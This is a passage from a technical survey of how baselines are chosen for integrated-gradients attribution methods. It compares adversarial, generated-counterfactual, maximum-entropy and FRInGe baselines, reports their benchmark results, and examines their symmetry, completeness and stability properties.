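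Whether zero means black depends on how the user scales the image. Users of ImageNet models usually subtract the dataset's average color and divide by its standard deviation, so zero is a medium gray and darker pixels have negative values. The range formula has no absolute value, so a dark pixel gets a negative range, which no change can satisfy. In the algorithm, the minus sign would reverse the untargeted step, so the step would lower the loss and give dark pixels negative scores. Taking the absolute value would fix this but leave the blind spot at medium gray. Zhu and colleagues do not say how they scaled their images.

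The proportional range had better insertion and deletion scores than a constant range on all the networks tested. The test may account for some of this advantage. If an insertion test starts from a black image, restoring a black pixel changes nothing, so ranking black pixels last doesn't lower a method's score.

### The reported gains

Zhu and colleagues tested 12 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They also changed the scoring. Earlier programs ranked the values within each color channel separately, whereas theirs ranks all the color values together. These are averages over the four networks (higher insertion and lower deletion are better):

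| Method | Insertion, new scoring | Deletion, new scoring | Insertion, old scoring | Deletion, old scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Attribution | 0.539 | 0.100 | 0.585 | 0.089 |
| AGI | 0.417 | 0.112 | 0.529 | 0.088 |
| AttEXplore | 0.368 | 0.108 | 0.545 | 0.066 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.226 | 0.060 | 0.374 | 0.053 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 38.21%. This figure and the 11.52% reduction in deletion scores match the averages over AGI and AttEXplore alone. With the old scoring, the insertion gain over AttEXplore shrinks to about 7%, and AttEXplore does slightly better on VGG-16 and has better deletion scores on all four networks. SmoothGrad has better deletion scores than Local Attribution under both scoring systems. Zhu and colleagues give deletion less weight because, on their theory, the order of the remaining features means little once the important ones are gone.

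Another of their experiments compared search ranges on Inception-v3. The insertion score peaked at $s = 10$, which allows twice the range they used elsewhere, and the deletion score got worse as the range narrowed. These results give little support to the idea that a tighter search is better. In the pseudocode, however, $s$ also sets the number of rival classes, so the experiment may have changed both at once.

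### Crossing through generated images

Another response to the objection is to still cross the boundary, but only through realistic images. This requires a model of which images are realistic. Sarpong and Commey describe the same trade-off in Shapley methods, where replacing a missing feature with values that fit the remaining ones keeps inputs realistic but requires first estimating how the features depend on each other.

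For images, researchers use a generative model, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. It turns a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image $G(z)$. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, run an ordinary gradient attack on the code instead of the pixels:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

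The search can reach only images that the generator can make. The result is a counterfactual, a realistic variant of the input that the classifier labels differently. For example, a handwritten 4 became a 9 as its left prong curled over.

Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues had already used such an image as a baseline in *medXGAN* (2022). Their generator takes one code $z_1$ for a patient's anatomy and another, $z_2$, for signs of disease, and $z_2 = 0$ produces a healthy version of the same anatomy. For a real scan, they search for the two codes that best reproduce it. Latent integrated gradients then averages the classifier's gradient over the images between the healthy version and the diseased one:

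$$\big[G(z_1, z_2) - G(z_1, 0)\big] \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_x f\big(G(z_1, \alpha z_2)\big)\, d\alpha$$

On brain scans, this method gave non-zero attribution to about a fifth as many pixels as integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline. The reduction is partly automatic, since any pixel that is the same in both generated images gets zero attribution.

The formula also loses completeness. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in each pixel, which is correct only if the images change along a straight line in pixel space. For $f(a, b) = ab$ and the path $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output rises by 1. The general path formula divides this into $1/3$ and $2/3$, but latent integrated gradients gives $1/3$ and $1/2$, which add up to $5/6$.

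In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) adapt the method to classifiers whose gradients are unavailable. To estimate a pixel's slope, they divide the change in the classifier's output between two successive images by the change in that pixel. But all the pixels change at once, so each one gets credit for the whole change in output. If one pixel rises steadily from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 2 while the output rises by 1, both get an attribution of 1, even if the classifier ignores one of them. This would explain why they got a meaningless heatmap when they tried a straight path from a black image.

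Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, concentrate on the path. They assume that realistic images form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A straight line between two photographs leaves this surface, and its midpoint is a double exposure. They train a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that turns images into codes and a generator that turns codes back into images. They then look for the shortest path between two codes, measured by how much the generated image changes at each step:

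$$E = \frac{1}{2\,\delta t} \sum_i \lVert G(z_{i+1}) - G(z_i) \rVert^2$$

The search starts from a straight line between the codes, keeps both ends fixed, and adjusts the points in between to reduce $E$. Unlike latent integrated gradients, the method multiplies each gradient by the local step, so it preserves completeness between the two generated endpoints.

On photographs of pets, the error in predicting the effect of perturbations fell from 7.65 for IG to 1.86. The heatmaps also changed less when an attacker altered the image to distort them. But the attack targeted IG's heatmaps, so the result doesn't show how well the method would withstand an attack on its own heatmaps. The baseline was still an all-black or all-white image. Zaher and colleagues added these images to the autoencoder's training data so that it could reproduce them. As a result, the surface meant to represent realistic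 images also includes blank ones.

### Medical scans with a healthy twin

The most thorough test of generated baselines comes from Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They point out that the blind spot of a zero baseline can hide a disease. In a pressure recording of the esophagus, for example, low values can indicate that normal muscle contractions are absent. They replace the zero baseline with a generated healthy version of the same recording and apply ordinary IG from that version to the real input.

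They use two generators. One is an autoencoder whose code they adjust with the classifier's gradients until the classifier sees a healthy patient. The other is a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it again, steering toward the healthy class without consulting the classifier. This table gives the share of attribution outside the region that experts had marked as diseased, where lower is better:

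| Method | Esophagus pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| IG, blurred baseline | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Latent integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| IG2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Autoencoder counterfactual, pixel difference only | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| IG, autoencoder counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| IG, diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

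Both generated baselines do best on the pressure recordings and the brain scans. On chest X-rays, the diffusion baseline is only slightly better than a blurred image, and the autoencoder baseline is slightly worse. The pixel difference between the scan and its healthy version does much worse than integrated gradients between the same two images, so the classifier's gradients add information beyond the generator's edits. Latent integrated gradients does poorly on two of the three data sets, although Geiger and colleagues ran it with their autoencoder instead of the original generator.

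They also prove that the error in the attributions is at most a constant times the baseline's distance from a perfect counterfactual. The proof requires the classifier's gradient to vary smoothly, which it does not in a ReLU network, but a synthetic experiment supports the conclusion. They implanted artificial tumors in healthy brain scans, so each original scan was a perfect counterfactual. The attributions got gradually worse as they moved the baseline away from the original scan.

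Attribution outside the marked region may be correct. Geiger and colleagues took the black-baseline attributions and kept only those inside the region. Removing pixels in the order given by these attributions did not consistently reduce the classifier's confidence fastest. They consider two possible explanations: the classifier uses information elsewhere in the image, or the removal itself confuses it. If the first is right, some of the attribution penalized in the table is correct.

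### The generator becomes part of the explanation

All these methods explain a classifier using a second network, and an error in the second network can look like a property of the classifier. The simplest case is an image that the generator cannot reproduce. Dravid and colleagues show poor reconstructions of unusually magnified scans, and Goldwasser and Hooker show faces whose eyes or hair changed before the attack began. In such cases, latent integrated gradients explains the classification of the reconstruction instead of the original image. Geiger and colleagues avoid this by ending the path at the real input, but their straight path can pass through unrealistic images along the way.

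Generated images may also be easier to classify than real ones. Dravid and colleagues' brain scan classifier correctly classified 85.2% of real scans and 99.2% of generated ones. They take this as a sign that the generator has captured what the classifier learned, since it was trained with the classifier's feedback. But it also means that the generated scans differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifier's output. Zaher and colleagues train the classifier itself on the autoencoder's reconstructions. This makes the two networks compatible, but a user who wants to explain an existing classifier cannot retrain it this way. *FRInGe* (2026) compares methods on a classifier trained without this step, and its version of manifold integrated gradients averages gradients instead of adding them up step by step, so its results do not test the original method.

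A more serious problem is that the generator can leave in place features the classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier recognizes pneumonia partly from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A generator that turns diseased lungs into healthy ones may leave the label in place. The label is then the same in the baseline and the input, so IG gives it zero attribution, however much the classifier relies on it. Completeness offers a partial check: if the classifier's output is barely lower for the healthy version than for the original X-ray, the generator has not removed what the classifier uses.

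Guiding the generator with the classifier would make it more likely to remove the label, but the search can then exploit the classifier's weaknesses again, through small changes that the generator happens to allow. A generator that doesn't use the classifier, like the diffusion model of Geiger and colleagues, avoids this problem but has no particular connection to the decision boundary.

More than one realistic change can move an input across the boundary. Sobieski and Biecek derived directions in latent space from five different photographs and applied each to 128 faces to change a classifier's prediction of age. The directions succeeded for about 96% of the faces on average, with little variation, but they altered the skin, eyes and chin in different ways, so each would lead to a different attribution.

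Recent work is more cautious about calling inputs "realistic". *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) follows a generative model that gradually transforms noise into an image. The intermediate images may look more structured than a blend of pixels, but the paper does not claim that they lie on the data manifold, and notes that appearance cannot prove it. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) uses no generator. It explains models of genetic data by following a path through the genotypes of real people in the study, so every point is an input that exists, but the explanation depends on who took part.

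## Measuring from an undecided prediction

Even a realistic counterfactual is an example of another class, so when IG runs from a handwritten 9 to a handwritten 4, the attribution reflects both new evidence for the 4 and the loss of evidence for the 9. Some researchers therefore look for a baseline on which the model has no preference. This baseline can be very close to an adversarial example, which lies just past a tie between two classes. The researchers choose it because the model is undecided there, whether or not it results from the smallest possible change.

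### Neutral for the model

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, points out that a baseline can be uninformative to people without being uninformative to the model. A classifier that separates black images from white ones, for example, would recognize a black baseline with confidence. Tan measures the model's indecision with entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A prediction's entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely. Tan's baseline is the input whose prediction has the highest entropy that gradient ascent can find. The search doesn't depend on the image to be explained, so the same baseline can be used for every prediction the model makes.

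On small artificial datasets with known relevant features, IG's attributions were most accurate with a baseline near the entropy maximum. The results on images were mixed. Tan replaced the top-ranked pixels and measured how uncertain the model became, with higher scores counting as better. On a simple digit classifier, the maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.321, and no other kind of baseline scored above 0.274. On a convolutional digit classifier, it scored 0.511, below an all-zero baseline at 0.531. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.445, just below random noise at 0.451. The test also favors Tan's method because the replacement pixels come from the maximum-entropy baseline.

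In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) define neutrality by how someone uses the model. If a bank refuses loans when the predicted risk of default exceeds a threshold, that threshold is the neutral output. Many inputs produce it, so they search for one that treats the features evenly. Suppose a single-layer model predicts a higher risk for larger debts and lower incomes. The search sets debt at its $p$-th percentile and income at its $(100-p)$-th, and raises $p$ until the model's output reaches the threshold. The baseline might then be an applicant at the 70th percentile for debt and the 30th for income.

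In a network with several layers, the same procedure works backward from the output, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. It also produces a separate baseline for each unit in the first hidden layer instead of a single input. Izzo and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on records of credit card clients, with a threshold of 0.5. Theirs was the only baseline for which removing features steadily reduced the model's confidence to zero on all the data. But removing a feature meant replacing it with its baseline value, so the model's output had to end near the threshold. In a second test, which retrained the model without the top-ranked features, their baseline did best on the credit card data but not on the artificial data.

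### Informed Baseline Search

Morasso and colleagues developed Informed Baseline Search, a method for classifiers with two classes that needs less computation. They want the baseline to be the closest point to the input that lies both on the decision boundary and within the region covered by the data. The method first collects many boundary points, then picks the closest one for each input.

To find a boundary point, the search starts at an input and repeatedly moves toward a randomly chosen training example of the class that is currently losing. If $F(b)$ is the probability of one of the classes at the current point $b$, and $r$ is the chosen example, the update is

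$$b \leftarrow b + |F(b) - 0.5|\;\gamma^t\,(r - b)$$

The factor $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, can shrink the steps over time so that the search doesn't loop. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the search starts at $(4, 0)$, where the first class has a probability of 0.9. The search picks a training example of the second class at $(-1, 5)$ and moves 0.4 of the way there, to $(2, 2)$. If the first class now has a probability of 0.3, the search picks an example of that class, say $(7, 2)$, and moves 0.2 of the way toward it, to $(3, 2)$. It continues until the probability is close enough to 0.5.

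Morasso and colleagues argue that the search must succeed, because every line between examples of opposite classes crosses the boundary and the step length is zero only on the boundary. These facts show that a boundary point exists and that the search won't stop anywhere else, but not that the search will reach the boundary, because if $\gamma$ is less than 1, the steps can become negligible first.

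The random targets are meant to keep the search near the data. Each step covers at most half the distance to a training example, so every point is a blend of real examples. This works well for clusters of points in a plane, but a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure. The search therefore avoids the tiny perturbations used in adversarial attacks, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic image.

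The third condition, closeness, is meant to prevent the line from the boundary point to the input from crossing the boundary again, which would make IG add up gradients from two unrelated stretches of boundary. Only the nearest point on the whole boundary is guaranteed to avoid this, since any crossing in between would be nearer still. If a nearer stretch lies outside the data, as it probably does in an image classifier, the line from the chosen point may cross it.

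### Reading the sign of an attribution

Many users of attribution methods keep only the absolute values of the scores. Morasso and colleagues object to this in medicine, where a doctor needs to know whether an increase in a measurement points toward health or disease. Their example is a model that distinguishes healthy people from Alzheimer's patients using the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. The researchers want a positive score if more volume moves a person toward the healthy class, and a negative score to indicate disease.

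Their preferred baseline does not provide this on its own. As with BIG on a linear model, moving from the nearest boundary point to the input changes each feature in the direction that favors the predicted class, so the attributions are positive. In their experiments, the nearest baseline gave only positive values, while distant ones gave both positive and negative values. They therefore recommend reading the change in each feature separately from its average slope along the path, the two factors in the IG formula.

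Suppose a patient's hippocampal volume is 2.5 and the nearest boundary point has a volume of 3. The change from the boundary point to the patient is $-0.5$. If the average slope of the "Alzheimer's" output is $-0.4$, the attribution is their product, $+0.2$. The positive attribution means that the patient's low volume, compared with an undecided case, contributed to the diagnosis. The negative slope means that a larger volume would have counted against it. A change of $+0.5$ and a slope of $+0.4$ would give the same attribution, but would mean that a high volume contributed to the diagnosis.

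All the tests of Informed Baseline Search used synthetic data with two classes, so there is no evidence yet about how the method performs on real scans or photographs. Two of the datasets had two features, one had three, and the last contained 2,500 simulated brain images, in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information about the class. On the two-feature datasets, the boundary points matched those of SplineCAM, a method that computes the boundary exactly in two dimensions. For the other datasets, Morasso and colleagues could check the points only in a two-dimensional projection. They compared the resulting attributions on a few examples.

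### A tie between two classes or among all of them

With two classes, a tie is the same as a maximum-entropy prediction, but with more classes they can be very different. If a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes assigns a probability of one half each to Labrador and golden retriever, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This is far below the maximum of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.91, which occurs when all the classes are equally likely.

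Measuring from a two-class tie explains why the model scored one class above a particular rival. At a uniform prediction, the margin over every rival is zero, so the same baseline can explain a class's whole lead over any of them, such as golden retriever or teapot.

However, a model may have no input with a uniform prediction. Suppose three classes have scores of $x$, $2x$ and 1 for an input $x$. The second and third tie for first place at $x = 0.5$. The first two are equal only at $x = 0$, where the third is higher, so all three are never equal. An image has many more values to adjust because it has so many pixels, but a uniform prediction from an image classifier with 1,000 classes requires all 1,000 scores to be equal at once.

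Cui and Fan consider it almost impossible to work out which input would produce a desired output from a deep network. Their example is an object detector, which outputs both class probabilities and the coordinates of a box. A black image doesn't bring either output to zero, and finding an input that does would be extremely hard. They therefore use a black image, with all pixels at zero, as the baseline and accept whatever the model predicts for it. For a classifier, a gradient search can often find an image that gives close to a chosen prediction. But very different images can lead to the same prediction, so the search also needs a rule for choosing among them.

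### FRInGe: a path through predictions

In *FRInGe* (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients), Martino and Tschiatschek choose the whole sequence of predictions before looking for images that produce it. The sequence starts from the model's prediction for the original image and aims for the uniform prediction, a target they take from Tan's maximum-entropy principle. They note that a user could instead aim for a tie between two chosen classes.

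Between these two predictions, the method follows the shortest path according to the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard way to measure distance between probability distributions. This distance gives more weight to changes in small probabilities: a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 counts about ten times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. The path is easy to compute because the square roots of a set of probabilities have squares that add up to one, so they form a point on a sphere of radius 1. The shortest path on a sphere is an arc of a great circle. If $\theta$ is the angle between the square roots of the original prediction $p$ and the target $q$, the arc is

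$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\sqrt{q}$$

Squaring each entry of $s(\alpha)$ turns it back into a probability.

For a prediction of $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, the square roots are about $(0.894, 0.316, 0.316)$, and for the uniform prediction they are about $(0.577, 0.577, 0.577)$. The two have equal weight halfway along the arc, so we can find that point by adding them, which gives $(1.472, 0.894, 0.894)$, and dividing by the length of the sum, 1.940. Squaring the result gives about $(0.576, 0.212, 0.212)$. In this case, that is close to the plain average of the two predictions, $(0.567, 0.217, 0.217)$.

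The method divides the arc into evenly spaced waypoints. A fully confident prediction needs about 125 steps with the settings Martino and Tschiatschek chose for ResNet-18, and about 42 with the ResNet-50 settings, which allow larger steps.

### From predictions back to pixels

At each step, the method computes the gradient $g$ of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next waypoint. Following this gradient directly would mostly change the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive. The method therefore corrects the direction with a matrix $G$, which estimates how much any small change in the image would alter the prediction. If $J$ contains the slopes of all the class scores with respect to the pixels,

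$$G = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)J$$

The corrected direction $v$ solves $(G + \lambda I)\,v = g$, where the small number $\lambda$ ensures a unique solution. Suppose an image has two pixels, $G$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the plain gradient is $g = (10, 1)$. The plain gradient moves the first pixel ten times as far as the second. If we ignore $\lambda$, the corrected direction is $(0.1, 1)$, which moves the second pixel ten times as far as the first.

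Two smoothness terms then make the changes less speckled. Let $L$ be an operator that compares each pixel with its neighbors. The full equation is

$$(G + \lambda I + \gamma_{\text{step}} L^{\top}L)\,v = g + \gamma_{\text{prior}} L^{\top}L\,x$$

The term with $\gamma_{\text{step}}$ penalizes steps that change neighboring pixels very differently. The term with $\gamma_{\text{prior}}$ removes fine detail from the image itself. The method then subtracts a multiple of $v$ from the image. It limits both the predicted change in the model's output and the distance moved in pixel space, because a long step could skip over important changes in the gradient.

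The method computes attributions from the class score with the trapezoidal rule, as in MFABA, with the signs reversed so that they describe the change from the endpoint back to the original image. By completeness, they should add up to the original image's class score minus the score at the endpoint the search reached, whether or not the model is undecided there.

The search often ends far from its target, a uniform prediction. The limit on pixel distance tends to leave it farther away, but even without the limit, the average gap on ResNet-50 was 2.4 on a scale where a uniform prediction scores 0 and a fully confident one scores 6.9. A prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes would have the same gap. On ResNet-18 the gap was only 0.15. The sums also contain numerical errors. With the limit, the attributions missed the true change in class score by about 1% on ResNet-18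 but by 42% on ResNet-50.

The method explains the class score, so the total is not the predicted class's lead over a rival, even if the prediction at the endpoint is perfectly undecided. Explaining the margin between the two classes instead would fix this, as it does for BIG.

### An uncertain prediction for an unchanged image

To find out what each part of the method contributes, Martino and Tschiatschek tried simpler versions on one photograph with ResNet-18. The simplest kept the waypoints but followed the plain gradient, without the matrix $G$ or the smoothness terms. The prediction became much more uncertain while the image looked almost unchanged, and the heatmap was speckled. Adding the matrix made the uncertainty rise more steadily, but the changes were still speckled. With both smoothness terms added, the changes were concentrated on parts of the object, and the uncertainty still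 rose.

An adversarial perturbation can therefore also produce an undecided prediction. A person would still see the object clearly in the altered photograph, and most of the evidence for its class is presumably still there, but a faint pattern has canceled that evidence's effect on the output. This is a serious problem for choosing a baseline by its neutrality, because an image with no evidence and an image whose evidence has been canceled can produce the same output. Tan's search also relies only on the output, so it could have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues' warning that attributions may pick up artifacts of the perturbation applies to an undecided endpoint as much as to a misclassified one.

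The smoothness terms are the part of FRInGe that addresses this, and they account for most of the measured improvement. These are average insertion scores on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs (higher is better):

| Version | ResNet-18 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 0.358 | 0.580 |
| With $G$, no smoothness terms | 0.347 | 0.557 |
| With $G$, image smoothing only | 0.409 | 0.672 |
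| Full method | 0.492 | 0.709 |

Adding $G$ alone slightly lowered the average score on all six networks tested. The average comparisons didn't include a version with the smoothness terms but without $G$, so they don't show whether $G$ helps once the steps are smooth. The insertion test restores pixels to a blurred image, which may favor methods that remove fine detail.

Smoothing alone is not sufficient either. In the single-photograph experiment, a version with only the image-smoothing term concentrated its changes in parts of the picture, but the entropy rose by only about 1% of its maximum. The model was almost as certain as before, so the endpoint was not neutral.

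### The cost, and a cheaper version

Solving for $v$ requires repeated passes through the network at every step, and each step has to wait for the previous one. Martino and Tschiatschek timed FRInGe against IG with 300 gradients per image on the same 64 photographs, using an Nvidia H100 graphics processor:

| Network | FRInGe (seconds per image) | IG (seconds per image) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
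| ResNet-18 | 55.1 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 228.2 | 11.6 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 319.2 | 15.3 | 20.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 159.8 | 14.9 | 10.7 |
| VGG-19 | 43.7 | 2.0 | 22.3 |

The full method takes more than five minutes to produce one explanation on ResNet-152, which is too slow for most uses. A faster version, FRInGe-B, treats the prediction as a choice between the explained class and all the others combined. Its target gives the explained class a probability of $1/C$, the same as in a uniform prediction. For ImageNet, the explained class gets 0.001 and the other classes combined get 0.999. With only two outcomes, the matrix $G$ depends on a single gradient, so FRInGe-B doesn't need the repeated passes to solve for $v$.

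In a separate timing test on Inception-v3, with much coarser steps for both versions, FRInGe-B took a median of 0.59 seconds per image, compared with 6.5 for FRInGe and 2.5 for IG. But its attributions missed the true change in class score by 48% on average, while FRInGe missed it by 5.5% and IG by 1%. With separately tuned settings, FRInGe-B nevertheless had better average insertion and deletion scores than the full method on five of six networks. (FRInGe itself had mixed results in a comparison with ten other attribution methods.)

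FRInGe-B is also closer to an ordinary attack than its derivation suggests. Without the smoothness terms, it moves the image in the direction that most quickly lowers the odds of the explained class against all the others. This direction also raises the loss fastest, so FRInGe-B steps in the same direction as an untargeted attack that uses the full gradient instead of its sign. The main differences are that its steps have a different length and that it aims for a probability of 0.001 instead of stopping when the label changes.

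This aim doesn't require the model to be undecided. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the remaining probability may be concentrated on a few other classes. In the extreme case, the model gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.001 and some other bird nearly all the rest. The baseline is then an image that the model confidently misclassifies, which using a neutral baseline was supposed to prevent.

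## Does an adversarial baseline remove arbitrary choices?

Methods that search for a baseline promise to take the choice away from the user. Pan and colleagues state that AGI does not rely on a reference input and so avoids the inconsistency that comes from choosing one. Wang and colleagues treat BIG as freeing users from baseline selection, and in *ABE*, Zhu and colleagues credit attack-based methods in general with finding critical features without a reference. It is true that nobody has to decide between a black image and a white one. But the search has settings of its own, and AGI and BIG set them differently:

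| Choice | BIG | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Distance measure | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | None stated, but every step moves all pixels equally |
| Attack | Closest result of PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoPGD | Targeted attack with signed steps |
| Step size | Varies with the attack and the network | 0.05 |
| Stopping rule | Up to 100 steps per attack | When the rival wins, or after 20 steps |
| Rival classes | Whichever class the search reaches at the shortest distance | 20 classes picked at random |
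| Path | Straight line | The curve that the attack followed |
| Output | Class score | Class probability, in the derivation |

These differences affect the results. In Wang and colleagues' localization test on the standard ResNet50, AGI scored lower than BIG on both share in box (0.48 against 0.54) and positive share (0.58 against 0.87).

Pan and colleagues first considered a version with fewer settings, which would lower the predicted class's output by steepest descent. Ideally, this would lead to a point where all the classes have equal outputs. They rejected it because the descent usually raises one particular rival class, and the user can't control which. Specifying the rivals in advance solves that problem, but someone then has to choose them or draw them at random.

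Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Attributions computed from different baselines answer different questions, so an automatic search for a baseline still determines which question is answered.

### How the distance measure changes the answer

The nearest boundary point depends on what "near" means. For the margin $2a + b - 2$ at the input $(1, 3)$, where the margin is 3, three common measures give three explanations:

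| Distance | Nearest boundary point | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | $(-0.2, 2.4)$ | $(2.4, 0.6)$ |
| Largest change to any feature | $(0, 2)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| Sum of the changes to all features | $(-0.5, 3)$ | $(3, 0)$ |

An attack with signed steps produces the explanation in the second row, because it changes both features by the same amount until the margin reaches zero. Each of the three explanations adds up to 3, so we cannot use completeness to choose between them. In any linear model, Euclidean distance divides the margin among the features in proportion to their squared weights, the largest-change measure divides it in proportion to their absolute weights, and the sum of changes gives all of it to the feature with the largest weight.

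In *ABE*, Zhu and colleagues defend signed steps as fair because every feature moves by the same amount. That is one reasonable meaning of fairness, but Euclidean distance also applies the same rule to every feature and gives a different answer.

Euclidean distance also depends on the units of each feature. Suppose someone records the first feature in units a tenth as large, so that its value becomes 10 and its weight becomes 0.2. The model makes the same predictions, but the attributions from the nearest boundary point change from $(2.4, 0.6)$ to about $(0.12, 2.88)$, and the second feature now ranks first. IG with a baseline of zero gives $(2, 3)$ in either unit, because the change in the weight cancels the change in the value. This dependence on units matters little for photographs, whose pixels share a scale, but a model that uses ages and incomes has no natural common unit. Dividing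 each feature by its standard deviation would provide one, but that is another choice.

### When two boundaries are almost equally near

A small change in the input can also move the nearest boundary point a long way. Suppose the features $a$ and $b$ cannot be negative and the margin is their product $ab$, so the classes tie wherever either feature is zero. At $(1, 1.01)$, the nearest tie is at $(0, 1.01)$. Only the first feature differs between that point and the input, so it receives the whole margin and the attributions are $(1.01, 0)$. At $(1.01, 1)$, the nearest tie is at $(1.01, 0)$ and the attributions are $(0, 1.01)$. The two inputs are about 0.014 apart and have the same margin, yet the entire attribution moves from the first feature to the second. IG from zero gives each feature 0.505 in both cases.

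Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They considered people who want to change a decision about themselves, such as a rejected application. An attribution is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever the person could make a change that brings the desired result, it points in the direction of such a change. For practically any definition of the desired result, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

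Their simplest illustration has one feature, $x$, and the output $x^2$, which a person wants to raise by a fixed amount. Someone far to the left of zero can do this only by moving left, and someone far to the right only by moving right. In the middle, either direction works. A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in the middle, where it would indicate neither direction even though both work.

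The change from an input to its nearest boundary point is always recourse sensitive, so for some models it must jump. Fokkema and colleagues found that it is continuous wherever the nearest point is unique. It never jumps if the target class occupies a convex region, as in a linear classifier with two classes, but few other models meet this condition. Inputs with several nearest points fill no volume, but every input close to one of them has a neighbor with a very different explanation, and in extreme cases that could be true of every input. BIG multiplies the change in each feature by an average slope, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but the $ab$ example shows that it can have the same jumps.

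*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that the stability of IG in a single-layer model depends mainly on the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. A baseline that moves with the input adds another source of change that a fixed baseline does not.

Whether an explanation jumps can depend on the distance measure. In the $ab$ example, reducing $a$ and $b$ in equal steps from $(1, 1.01)$ leads to the baseline $(0, 0.01)$, and a straight line from there gives attributions of $(0.51, 0.50)$. The same procedure from $(1.01, 1)$ gives $(0.50, 0.51)$, so the jump disappears.

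AGI is also less prone to jumps when the competing boundaries belong to different rival classes, because it adds up the explanations for all the rival classes it samples. However, because it samples them randomly, two runs on the same photograph can give different results. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting every direction that would work instead of a single one. For the $ab$ model, the user would see that lowering either feature to zero removes the margin, which is more informative than either attribution alone.

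### Does a curved path break symmetry?

Wang and colleagues say that BIG satisfies every axiom that IG does, but they expect AGI to fail symmetry because its path is not straight. To show why a straight path matters, they consider the function $\min(a, b)$ and a path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The second feature gets all the credit along this path, although the features are interchangeable and have equal values at both ends. They add that a straight line would give each feature 1, which cannot be right because the output rises by only 1 in total.

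The minimum is an awkward example because the straight line runs along $a = b$, where the function has a kink and the slopes that IG needs do not exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out the same difficulty for the maximum of two features and use the product $ab$ instead. With the product, for a path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ that never turns back, one feature's attribution is the area under the path in the unit square, and the other's is the area above it. The two attributions are equal for the straight line but unequal for a path that bows to one side.

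The objection to AGI rests on a theorem by Sundararajan and colleagues, false as stated, that only the straight line preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that selects curved paths and still satisfies the symmetry axiom, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives another. Both rules use the fact that the axiom applies only when two interchangeable features are equal to each other in both the input and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas proved that in this case, a path along which each feature changes in only one direction preserves symmetry exactly when the two features stay equal throughout, so the path can otherwise bend.

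AGI usually satisfies this axiom. If two features start with equal values and are interchangeable for both the predicted class and the rival, they have equal slopes at every step, so their values stay equal and they get equal attributions. If they are interchangeable for the predicted class but not for the rival, their values diverge and normally end up different, so the axiom does not apply. AGI could violate the axiom only if the two values diverged and then happened to be equal again at the end.

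BIG has the more serious problem. For the margin $ab$ at $(1, 1)$, the two features are interchangeable and equal. The nearest ties are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the search has to return one of them, so one feature gets an attribution of 1 and the other gets 0. This does not violate the symmetry axiom as written, because the features have different values in the baseline. But the user supplied only the model and the input, and the features are identical in both, so the procedure as a whole, including the search, does not preserve symmetry. Signed steps would reach $(0, 0)$ and give each feature one half.

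An exact search preserves symmetry whenever a single boundary point is nearest to the input. If two interchangeable features had different values at that point, swapping them would give a second boundary point at the same distance, so their values must be equal. The exact version of BIG can therefore lose symmetry only at inputs with several nearest boundary points, which is also where its explanations can change abruptly.

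### Completeness with several endpoints

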